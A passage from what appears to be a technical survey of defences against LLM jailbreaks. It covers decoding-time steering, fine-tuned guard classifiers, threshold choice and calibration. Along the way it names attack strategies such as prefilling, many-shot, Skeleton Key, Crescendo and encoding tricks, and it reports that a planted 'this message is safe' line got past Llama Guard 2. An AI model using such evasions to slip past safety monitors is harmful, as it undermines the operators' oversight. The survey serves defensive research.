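| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 10 | 49 | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeDecoding | 8 | 46 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SSD | 4 | 5 | 69.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single neuron | 2 | 4 | 78.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 26 | 3 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SafeDecoding | 16 | 13 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
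| Qwen3-8B, SSD | 22 | 1 | 93.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, single neuron | 8 | 1 | 93.3 | 45.1 |

The single-neuron method has the best overall balance in these tests. On Qwen3 it left mathematics performance unchanged, but the model answered only 45 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 60 per cent. SafeDecoding did worse on Qwen3 than its results on older models would suggest, and prefilling attacks succeeded more often with it than with no defence.

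The figures for SSD call for some caution because they come from the developers of a competing method. In their tests, ten-token prefilling succeeded against Vicuna with SSD 26 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests, although the success rates without a defence were almost the same.

### Routing by risk in SafeThinker

SafeThinker chooses how to handle a prompt before the answer begins. A small classifier uses the target's last hidden layer, the internal numbers from which the target computes token scores, to estimate the probabilities that the prompt is harmful or safe. Fang and colleagues trained the classifier on about 11,000 prompts. If the two probabilities differ by more than 0.7, a prompt classified as harmful gets a fixed refusal, and one classified as safe goes to the expert, which writes the whole answer. The expert doesn't refuse everything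 because its training included helpful answers.

For prompts in between, the system uses the expert to steer the target model. It compares the two models' distributions over their shared candidate tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the distributions have the same proportions and close to 0 when they favour different tokens. If the similarity is below 0.2, the expert alone chooses the token. Otherwise the system averages the two distributions, with a weight of 0.8 on the expert. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues steer only the first two tokens, though they describe the method as step-by-step reasoning.

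On Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier sent nearly all jailbreaks to steering, including all 100 PAIR prompts and 98 of 100 GCG prompts. It marked all 1,319 mathematics problems and 152 of 160 MT-Bench prompts as safe. With a cut-off of 0.8 instead of 0.7, it sent 159 of the 160 MT-Bench prompts to steering. This sensitivity is worrying because Fang and colleagues justify the cut-off with the same attack sets they use in their main results. The harmless sets also contain few requests that sound dangerous.

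| Target | Defence | PAIR success | DeepInception success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 9% | 23.2% | 6.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | SafeDecoding | 0% | 0.7% | 5.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | SafeThinker | 0% | 0% | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 70% | 84.8% | 7.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeDecoding | 14% | 1.3% | 7.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeThinker | 0% | 0.7% | 6.92 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeThinker was weakest against a set of encoded and otherwise obfuscated prompts, 9.4 per cent of which were counted as successful attacks. The paper's example of a failure from this set is a base64-encoded request to hack a government database. The model misread it and wrote about painting a portrait, so some of the 9.4 per cent may be harmless nonsense. Prefilling attacks succeeded 3 to 6 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B but 12 to 14 per cent on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

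### Inserting the refusal directly

In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi use no expert. For each prompt, they calculate how the target's weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely answer, and do the same for "Sorry". They compare these two gradients with reference gradients from ten safe and ten unsafe prompts. If both resemble the unsafe pattern closely enough, the system starts the response with "Sorry, I can't" and lets the target continue. This guarantees the opening under any sampling method, but the target can still comply afterwards.

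The method builds on GradSafe, which uses only "Sure". On XSTest, requiring both signals reduced the share of harmless questions that the detector flagged from 7.1 to 3.3 per cent, but raised the share of harmful ones that it missed from 5 to 9 per cent. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it raised false alarms from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent and reduced misses from 34 to 27 per cent.

Chiniya and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of harmful prompts whose responses contain no refusal phrase. Their system inserts such a phrase whenever it flags a prompt, so the rate mostly measures how well the detector works, not whether the target complied after the phrase. The 0.19 per cent rate on AdvBench is also little evidence of protection against jailbreaks, because AdvBench requests are plain and the undefended models already refused 99.5 per cent of them.

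### Predicting how the answer will end

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained *ProbGuard* to predict whether an answer will turn harmful. They stopped target models after the first few tokens of an answer and sampled 16 continuations. A judge model labelled each continuation, and the share of harmful ones became the training target. If an answer opens with a refusal but four of its 16 continuations comply, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard can therefore learn that a refusal is unreliable, which a classifier that labels only the visible words might miss.

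The guard reads the prompt and, at each step, the target's 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities. Like AlignBeam, it translates tokens between vocabularies, so it can work with targets from different model families. In the jailbreak tests, it estimated the risk after ten tokens and stopped the answer if the risk exceeded a threshold. It therefore filters the target's answers rather than steering them.

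On Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 54 to 0.8 per cent on AdvBench requests and from 38 to 0.7 per cent on HarmBench requests. With Llama Guard 3, also limited to the first ten tokens, the rates were 3.7 and 1.2 per cent. With a 0.6-billion-parameter ProbGuard, both rates were 2.8 per cent.

The probabilities may contribute less than the training method. A version given only the chosen tokens estimated risk almost as accurately on Qwen3-8B, with a mean squared error of 0.016 compared with 0.014, although the gap was wider on Llama 3. The training set contains 3,000 harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues report neither helpfulness nor over-refusal, so the low attack success rates don't show how many harmless answers the guard would cut off.

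### Costs and comparability

| Method | Trigger | Response | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | None; it always steers | Steers two tokens | 2–7% more time per token |
| SSD | Low agreement over seven tokens | Adds the expert's candidates and raises α | 8–29% less time per token |
| Single neuron | Accumulated disagreement | Steers one token, then resets | 17.8 tokens per second, against 17.0 for SSD |
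| SafeThinker | Estimated risk of the prompt | Refuses, hands over to the expert, or steers two tokens | Close to the undefended model |
| Gradient-controlled decoding | Gradients for "Sure" and "Sorry" | Inserts the refusal opening | 13–18 milliseconds more before the first token |
| ProbGuard | Estimated risk after ten tokens | Stops the answer | About 36 milliseconds per answer for the 8-billion version |

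SecDecoding falls between a fixed limit and continuous steering, since its maximum strength halves about every 14 tokens.

Only the first two speeds in the table are directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured them together. As with SecDecoding, part of SSD's speed advantage comes from comparing it with a target that doesn't use speculative decoding. SafeThinker's figure comes from mathematics and database queries, which the classifier almost always sends straight to the expert, so it leaves out the time that steering adds.

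Attack success rates are comparable within each paper but not between papers, because the judges differ. Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used Qwen-max, Fang and colleagues used DeepSeek, and the ProbGuard paper used GPT-5. The measured rate can depend heavily on the judge, even for the same attack on the same model. DeepInception's ready-made template had a 100 per cent success rate against undefended Vicuna under Xu and colleagues' keyword judge, but 58 per cent under Qwen-max.

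## Filtering with a classifier fine-tuned on observed jailbreaks

Unlike steering, filtering doesn't require the target's token probabilities, so an operator can place a guard classifier in front of any model, including one that another company runs. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, developers can fine-tune it on examples of that jailbreak without changing the target.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

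The usual starting point is Llama Guard, a series of open models that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text. The system inserts the user's prompt into a template that describes the task, marks where the prompt begins and ends, and includes an instruction to give a verdict. The first token the model generates is "safe" or "unsafe".

Developers fine-tune the model on filled-in templates x, each followed by the correct word y, and minimise

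L = −log p(y | x)

The guard is trained with the same loss as an expert model, but its target is one word instead of a whole refusal. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) masks the tokens of the template and the prompt, so that errors in predicting them don't count towards the loss. The guard therefore learns to classify jailbreak prompts but not to write them. If training raises the probability of "unsafe" after a jailbreak prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

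A guard model that outputs whichever label is more likely, "safe" or "unsafe", blocks a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" exceeds about 0.5. An operator can instead use that probability as a score and set a different threshold, such as 0.3.

Training sets normally include harmless prompts labelled "safe". Without them, the model could minimise its loss by labelling every prompt "unsafe", much as SafeDecoding's expert learned to refuse in general.

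### Checking the request or the answer

A filter can inspect the prompt, the answer or both. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that a filter can also inspect the target model's internal states, as SafeThinker's prompt classifier does.

A guard that checks the prompt can run before the target writes anything, so the user can read the answer as it is generated. It may also recognize an attack by its form, such as a role-play frame or a strange suffix, even if the harmful request is hard to identify. But it can't check how the target will respond, so it also blocks prompts that the target would have refused or misunderstood. If the target can decode a cipher that the smaller guard can't, the guard can judge the prompt only by its form.

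A guard that checks answers may catch jailbreaks that are hard to recognise from the prompt. For example, a prompt about hackers in a story may produce plainly worded instructions. However, attackers can also ask for the answer in code, and the system must either hold text back until the guard has checked it or stop partway through the answer, as ProbGuard does. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) checks only prompts because it assumes that an operator can find harmful answers after sending them but can't check them while the target is writing, since that would be too slow or expensive or would require human reviewers.

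Checking prompts has two less obvious weaknesses. First, Llama Guard 2 reads at most 8,192 tokens, and Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of anything longer, so an attacker could try to hide the harmful part there. Second, the guard is a language model and may follow instructions in the text it is judging. The original version of many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model answering harmful questions, never got past Llama Guard 2. It got past the guard after the researchers added a sentence to each user message saying that the message was safe and the guard should assess it as safe.

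### Rapid Response step by step

Rapid Response assumes that attackers will eventually get past any fixed defence, and tries to repair the defence as quickly as possible.

1. The defender collects a few successful jailbreaks for each attack strategy, in some tests only one.
2. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, writes 1,000 new prompts per strategy. Each time it receives an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, summarises the strategy, and applies it to the new request. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation.
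3. The defender fine-tunes Llama Guard 2, which has eight billion parameters, on about 6,000 observed and generated jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts. The harmless ones come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
4. The defender resets the threshold so that the system refuses as often as it did before the update.

Llama-3.1-70B has had safety training, so the researchers write the beginning of its answer to get it to comply, as in a prefilling attack. The fine-tuning is light, using LoRA with a rank of 8 and one pass through the roughly 12,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 375 updates.

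The last step matters for the comparison because any guard can stop more attacks by blocking more prompts of every kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old guard blocked 2 per cent of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5. If 2 per cent of those prompts score above 0.7 after fine-tuning, 0.7 becomes the new threshold. Attack success then falls only if the new guard separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts better than the old one. Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the training prompts, so the refusal rate can still differ on new prompts.

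Some generated prompts are unfaithful copies. One example in the paper is a string of number codes that decodes to a vague question about secure access to a network. Another uses the wording of a jailbreak to request a household device that would warn a community of an emergency. Both requests are close to harmless, but the training set labels them "unsafe". Such examples train the guard to block prompts for their style, regardless of the request. This helps against jailbreaks in the same style, but it probably also makes the guard block harmless prompts written that way, as happened to models trained on WildJailbreak's attacks without the harmless look-alikes.

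### Six strategies and their variants

Peng and colleagues tested the updated guard on new requests that used the same six strategies, and on altered versions that imitate an attacker trying to get around the update.

| Strategy | Observed form | Altered variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model revises the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
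| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning instead of a refusal | The prompt also dictates an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | It contains more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves gradually towards the request | The user's messages are in code |
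| Cipher | The request is in a letter-shift cipher or number codes | The request is in Morse code |

The training, same-strategy and variant sets each used 100 AdvBench requests, with no request in more than one set. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all now obsolete. An attack counted as successful if it passed the guard and a judge model classified the target's answer as harmful.

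After the guard was fine-tuned on one observed example of each strategy, plus the generated examples, attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the variants. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but this result makes the method look a little better than it is, because the guard had just trained on other WildChat prompts. Peng and colleagues note that Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen any before that training.

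The 240-fold reduction is also less precise than it sounds. The test used 1,700 attacks, from six strategies, 100 requests and three targets, excluding many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o, where it never worked. If, hypothetically, 30 per cent had succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave about two successes, and two more would halve the factor. The result for variants rests on more cases and is more useful, because attackers whose prompt is blocked will change it. However, the researchers prepared the variants in advance, without feedback from the updated guard.

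### Four other ways to use the same examples

Peng and colleagues gave the observed and generated jailbreaks to four other defences.

The first uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular sequences of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern for each jailbreak and has up to five attempts to make it match the jailbreak without matching known harmless prompts. The system blocks any prompt that matches any pattern. On the same strategies, this was the only alternative that came close to the fine-tuned guard, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example. On the variants, it lost much more of its effect than the guard did.

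The table of strategies suggests why. A pattern written for Skeleton Key might match an instruction to put "Warning" before an answer. The Skeleton Key variant keeps that instruction, so the pattern should still match. The variants of PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo and Cipher change the characters in the prompt through misspellings, a new frame or a new code. A pattern that depends on the old characters no longer matches, even if a human reader would see the same trick. A language model has learned from its training text that many different wordings mean the same thing, and fine-tuning can build on that. The model may also learn that encoded text is suspicious in general, which would explain how training on one code could help with another.

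The embedding method uses a small, fixed model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then fits a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a jailbreak from those numbers. Only the regression's weights adapt to jailbreaks. This method also got considerably worse on the variants.

The few-shot method finds the five known jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt and gives them to an unmodified Llama Guard 2 as examples. It worked better on variants than the patterns or the embeddings did, but not as well as fine-tuning.

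The fourth defence steers the target with reminders instead of blocking prompts or responses. For each known jailbreak, Claude writes a short reminder that makes the target refuse the jailbreak but still answer a similar harmless prompt. When a user sends a prompt, the system finds the most similar known jailbreak and adds its reminder. This sometimes worked better on the variants than on the original strategies, perhaps because a reminder to consider the ethics of a request applies however the attacker phrases it.

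### What the generated prompts contribute

When fine-tuned on one observed jailbreak per strategy and no generated prompts, the guard let through 12 per cent of attacks, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. With 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, it let through about 1.3 per cent. The researchers repeated the observed jailbreaks in the first training set until it was as large as the second, so the improvement comes from the variety of the prompts, not longer training.

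Generated prompts roughly halved attack success against the regular expressions and the embeddings. They hardly improved the reminders, but without any generated prompts, the reminders had done better than fine-tuning. A defender with one example and no time to generate more might therefore start with a reminder and add a fine-tuned guard later.

The number of prompts mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Replacing the weakest model, which had eight billion parameters, with the strongest reduced attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40 per cent but barely helped the other defences. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

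### What has to go right

Rapid Response depends on someone noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues suggest monitoring for new attacks and rewarding people who report them, but an attacker who keeps a working prompt private may go undetected for a long time. Automatic monitoring also needs a judge that recognises harmful answers, and these judges make mistakes.

The classifier also works only if the next attack resembles the observed one. The six variants change a known trick, so they provide little evidence about how the classifier handles new families of attack.

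Even a quick and successful repair comes after some harmful answers have reached users. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the approach better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges with a jailbroken model than to cases where a single answer could cause great harm.

### DecipherGuard's decoder

Yang and colleagues later built DecipherGuard to address particular weaknesses of Llama Guard. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that was introducing a customer chatbot. The researchers took 1,879 unsafe prompts and disguised each with ten attacks, including "Do Anything Now", DeepInception, program code, translation into Zulu, a letter-shift cipher and Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Llama Guard 3 blocked 82 per cent of the plain prompts and 57 per cent of the disguised ones. It blocked only 3 per cent of those in Base64 and 5 per cent of those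 in the cipher.

DecipherGuard first tries to restore the original text. It decodes Base64, sends Zulu to a translation service, and tries the possible shifts of the cipher until a language detector identifies English. (In the printed pseudocode, each shift starts from the previous result, so the shifts add up and reach only 14 of the 26 positions. Shifting the original text each time fixes this.) Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on 940 of the disguised prompts, then classifies the result. Decoding raises the median time per prompt from 333 to 371 milliseconds.

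| Version | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% |
| With the decoder | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% |
| With both | 94.1% |

The decoder helps a great deal without fine-tuning but adds less than two points after it. One reason is that the training and test prompts come from the same ten attacks, so the fine-tuned guard can learn to recognise the encodings directly. The researchers also split the prompts at random within each attack, so the guard may have been trained on a test request under a different attack. The 94 per cent result is therefore for the lowest of the four grades of novelty.

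All 940 training prompts are labelled "unsafe". To measure the effect on harmless prompts, Yang and colleagues tested 2,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and reported a combined score, √(share of attacks blocked × share of harmless prompts passed). The published values imply that the guard blocked about 1 per cent of harmless instructions, up from about 0.1 per cent before. This is still low, but none of those instructions was encoded or placed in a jailbreak template. The decoder's main advantage may be on such prompts, since a guard that reads the decoded text can pass a harmless Base64 message, while one trained on raw Base64 may block all Base64 messages.

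### AdaptiveGuard and unfamiliar prompts

DecipherGuard's developers have to know which disguises to decode. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a second system from the same collaboration, is designed to detect new jailbreaks automatically and learn from them while in use. The paper begins with another test of Llama Guard, on 100 unsafe prompts and three disguised versions of each. Llama Guard blocked 72 per cent of the plain prompts, 50 per cent of those split into pieces by a template, 20 per cent of those in program code, and 12 per cent of those in Base64.

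AdaptiveGuard is far smaller than Llama Guard. It is a fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, with 137 million parameters and an added layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe". To decide whether a prompt is unfamiliar, the system averages the internal numbers from the model's second-to-last layer into a list f(x), and computes its distance from the average list μ of the safe training prompts and from that of the unsafe ones:

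d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

The matrix Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. With only one number, d would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. The system flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a limit that 99 per cent of the training prompts fall below.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts from ten attacks and 954 ordinary prompts, some of them unsafe. It found 95.5 per cent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 per cent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The task may be easier than it sounds, because every ordinary training prompt was shorter than 100 characters and many jailbreak templates are much longer. Their length alone would make them look unfamiliar to the detector, and a long but harmless prompt might look unfamiliar too. The researchers had also used about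 17,000 other jailbreak prompts in training to help the detector separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

The guard then updates itself on flagged prompts, one at a time. On 50 held-out prompts for each attack, it reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. The Zulu and Base64 attacks took the most updates. GPT-2 almost certainly can't decode Base64, so it must have learned to block the encoding itself.

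Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A deployed guard would also learn from the detector's false alarms. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 3.5 per cent of ordinary prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. The detector would then flag about 35 ordinary prompts for each jailbreak, and if the system labelled every flagged prompt unsafe, the guard would mostly learn to block harmless prompts. People could still use the detector to choose which prompts to review, then use the jailbreaks they confirm in a procedure like Rapid Response.

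### Gamma-Guard's adapters

Some attackers try to make the guard misclassify a harmful text without using a jailbreak template. They may add a meaningless suffix, replace words with synonyms or rewrite sentences. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, found that a suffix shifts the guard's internal representation of the text in the first layer, but the guard's classification changes only in the last few layers.

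They leave the guard's weights as they are and add small trainable components called adapters. The main one corrects the first layer's output x:

x_new = x + γ W₂ max(0, W₁x)

W₁ reduces the 4,096 numbers for each token to 512, and W₂ expands them again. The factor γ starts close to zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. If γ and W₂ both start at exactly zero, neither receives a gradient and training never begins, so γ needs a tiny random starting value. Further adapters adjust how much weight the guard gives each token, and a filter smooths its early layers. Together they add less than 0.1 per cent to the parameters and about 2 per cent to the running time.

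Lv and colleagues trained the adapters on 300 original texts and 300 altered ones. The next table gives Llama Guard 3's accuracy, with ranges across 12 kinds of alteration.

| Dataset | Altered texts, before | Altered texts, after | Unaltered texts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0–18% | 86–100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 0–12% | 90–100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 0–35% | 66–100% | 92% |

On unaltered texts the guard scored 100 per cent before training, partly because the researchers kept only labels that Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and human reviewers agreed on. The eight-point drop after training is still large for a filter that would see mostly unaltered text. The trained guard still did worst on rewritten sentences, scoring 66 and 73 per cent for two methods on AdvBench. The training texts came from the same three datasets as the test texts, and the paper doesn't describe attackers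 searching again for alterations that defeat the adapted guard.

### Whether new attacks push out old ones

Each update to a guard changes weights set by earlier training, so the guard may lose its ability to judge ordinary prompts or recognize earlier jailbreaks. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

AdaptiveGuard's tests mostly cover ordinary prompts. After the guard learned any one of the ten attacks, its F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts was 85 to 86 per cent, a change of no more than 0.4 points. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that a guard flags with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. When Yang and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the median F1 score was 80 per cent.

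If the F1 scores refer to the unsafe class, a guard that called every prompt unsafe would score 2 × 640/(640 + 954), or about 80 per cent, because 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe. On that reading, the fully retrained guard did no better than this baseline, and the LoRA version scored only about five points higher. LoRA seems to limit forgetting, but F1 is a poor measure of how many harmless prompts a guard still lets through.

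The evidence that AdaptiveGuard still blocks earlier jailbreaks after learning new ones is weaker. In one experiment, a single guard learned all ten attacks in sequence and blocked every test prompt, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But by their description, they tested each attack right after the guard had learned it and didn't retest the first attack after the tenth. They also report no results on harmless prompts for this experiment, and a guard that had drifted towards blocking everything would have achieved the same perfect score.

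Rapid Response doesn't answer this question either, because its guard learns all six strategies together. As a precaution, a developer can keep every observed and generated jailbreak and, when a new one appears, fine-tune the original guard again on the whole collection. This takes little compute, since six strategies need only a few hundred updates. Testing the new guard on all the old attacks before release would reveal any that it no longer blocks.

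## Setting the guard's threshold and the cost to harmless users

A guard classifier scores each request, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. Because jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic, even an accurate guard can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Choosing a threshold is even harder when the scores are unreliable, as they often are under attack.

### From a score to a decision

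The score comes from the two label tokens. If f(safe) and f(unsafe) are the guard's scores for these tokens before the softmax, then

s = exp(f(unsafe)) / (exp(f(safe)) + exp(f(unsafe)))

and the system blocks the request when s exceeds a threshold t. Lowering t adds requests to the blocked set and never removes any, so the guard catches more attacks and blocks more harmless requests.

*CT0* (2026), which introduces a model for cybersecurity work, measured this trade-off on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 210 harmless look-alikes from WildJailbreak's test set. With a threshold of 0.3, the model's fast classifier caught 88.9 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of the look-alikes. With a threshold of 0.2, the figures were 95.5 and 16.2 per cent. The lower threshold therefore catches about 130 more attacks and wrongly flags 20 more harmless prompts, which looks like a good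 trade-off only because the test contains almost ten attacks for every harmless prompt.

The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose that a missed attack does C times as much harm as a needless refusal, and that s is the true probability of an attack. Passing the request then costs sC on average and blocking it costs 1 − s, so the system should block when

s > 1/(1 + C)

With C = 99, the threshold is 0.01. The rule works only if the scores match real frequencies. The scores also have to be spread out, which is a problem for some guards that reason before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 per cent of the scores from one such guard, for images and text, were at zero or one, which left no range for tuning a threshold. When limited to flagging 1 per cent of harmless inputs, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall,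 the share of harmful inputs it catches.

### One hundred jailbreaks in a million requests

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are jailbreaks, and a guard blocks 95 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the harmless requests. It then blocks 95 jailbreaks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so jailbreaks make up less than 2 per cent of what it blocks.

Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to mass surveillance, explains the result. In terms of odds, it is

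attacks / harmless among flagged requests = (0.95 / 0.005) × (100 / 999,900) ≈ 1/53

A flag is strong evidence of an attack, because it multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by 190. But the odds before the flag were about one to 10,000, so they rise only to about one to 53, and an attack is still unlikely. For half of the blocked requests to be attacks, the guard would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

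Whether 5,000 needless refusals are too many depends on what happens after a flag. Refusing one in 200 harmless requests may be tolerable if users can rephrase and carry on. If the operator suspended an account after every flag, nearly all the suspensions would be mistakes.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in a related task, detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, so a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 per cent, one alert in 250 would be true. The detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless cases, but 38.7 per cent of harmless cases chosen to be difficult.

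For this reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) judges detectors by the share of jailbreaks they catch while flagging only a very small share of harmless prompts, for example 0.1 per cent. In the example above, even that rate would cause about 1,000 needless refusals.

### A second check on flagged requests

An operator can send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate model or to a person, and block only those that the second check confirms as attacks. Suppose this check confirms 95 per cent of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless requests. In the last row of the table, the first guard also has a lower threshold, so it flags 99 per cent of attacks and 3 per cent of harmless requests.

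| | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Guard and second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Guard with lower threshold and second check | 94 | 600 | 14% |

The second check runs on only 0.5 per cent of all requests in the middle row and 3 per cent in the last, so it can use a lot of compute per request. But it wrongly clears 5 per cent of the attacks it receives, so the middle row has five fewer blocked attacks than the first. Lowering the first threshold sends more attacks to the second check, which makes up for most of this loss. The system still blocks only about an eighth as many harmless requests as the guard alone.

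The 2 per cent figure is doubtful. The first model has already wrongly flagged every harmless request that reaches the second check, often because the request contains alarming words, and the second model may well make the same mistake. If the second model confirmed 20 per cent of these flags, the system in the middle row would block 1,000 harmless requests, and only 8 per cent of the requests it blocked would be attacks.

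*CT0* suggests this worry is justified. Its slower model, which writes out a verdict, caught 96.6 per cent of the WildJailbreak attacks and wrongly flagged 14.3 per cent of the harmless look-alikes. Those results are only slightly better than the fast classifier's at a threshold of 0.2.

The paper also tested a cascade that sends only prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a second model. The cascade caught 94.4 per cent of attacks, flagged 14.8 per cent of look-alikes, and used the second model on about a third of the prompts. (In the earlier test, only 88.9 per cent of attacks scored above 0.3. A cascade that passed everything below 0.3 could not have caught more than that, so the scores or the rule must have differed.) Attacks made up 98.4 per cent of the prompts the cascade flagged. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would bring that share below 0.1 per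 cent, although ordinary requests should trigger fewer false alarms than look-alikes do.

### Measuring confidence calibration

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

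Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Confidence refers to the chosen label, so an unsafe score of 0.1 counts as a "safe" verdict with 90 per cent confidence.

If 100 verdicts are grouped into two bins by confidence, the first might hold 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95 per cent, of which 48, or 80 per cent, are right. The second would then hold 40 verdicts, and if their average confidence is 65 per cent and 26 of them are right, their accuracy is also 65 per cent. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the verdicts, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

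A guard with a low ECE can still miss attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, cites earlier work for the point that ECE is an average and so doesn't show where in the score range the errors lie. If ten of 10,000 requests are jailbreaks and the guard labels all ten safe with 99 per cent confidence, these errors change the ECE by at most 0.1 percentage points.

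### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of calibration in guard classifiers. It covers nine open guards, most of which have newer successors. Liu and colleagues consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10 per cent poor. Average ECE ranged from 14.4 per cent (WildGuard) to 28.5 per cent (the first Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4 per cent (MD-Judge) to 28.0 per cent (one of the HarmBench classifiers) on answers.

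Most of the guards were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 per cent confidence. The Llama Guard models usually erred towards "safe". Among the real user prompts in ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones and missed half of the toxic ones.

The guards were much worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 16.1 per cent across the ordinary prompt benchmarks and 46.2 per cent on prompts from attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. WildGuard's rose from 14.4 to 34.9 per cent. Prompt length doesn't explain this, since Llama Guard 3's error was larger on the shortest jailbreaks than on the longest. The guards were better calibrated when judging the answers to these attacks, with an ECE of 20.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and 13.1 per cent for WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak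 changes the prompt more than it changes the answer.

However, overconfidence can't explain most of WildGuard's result. Its F1 score on the jailbreak prompts was 92.8 per cent. If all of these prompts are harmful, as the way they were collected suggests, WildGuard caught about 87 per cent of them. Its wrong verdicts can then account for at most 13 points of the ECE, and the rest must come from correct verdicts with low confidence. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still catch those attacks, but one with a higher threshold might not.

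Reliability also depended on which model had written the answer. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2 per cent on answers by Qwen and 37.3 per cent on answers by Koala. The first Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5 per cent on answers by Llama 2 to 49.4 per cent on answers by Solar. Each group contained only 33 to 69 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Liu and colleagues think guards trained on one model's answers transfer poorly to others. An operator who replaces the target model should therefore test the answer filter again.

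A further experiment suggests that the answer filters partly rate the prompt instead of the answer. When the researchers replaced every answer with the same blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63 per cent after harmless prompts and 16 per cent after harmful ones.

### Three ways to rescale the scores

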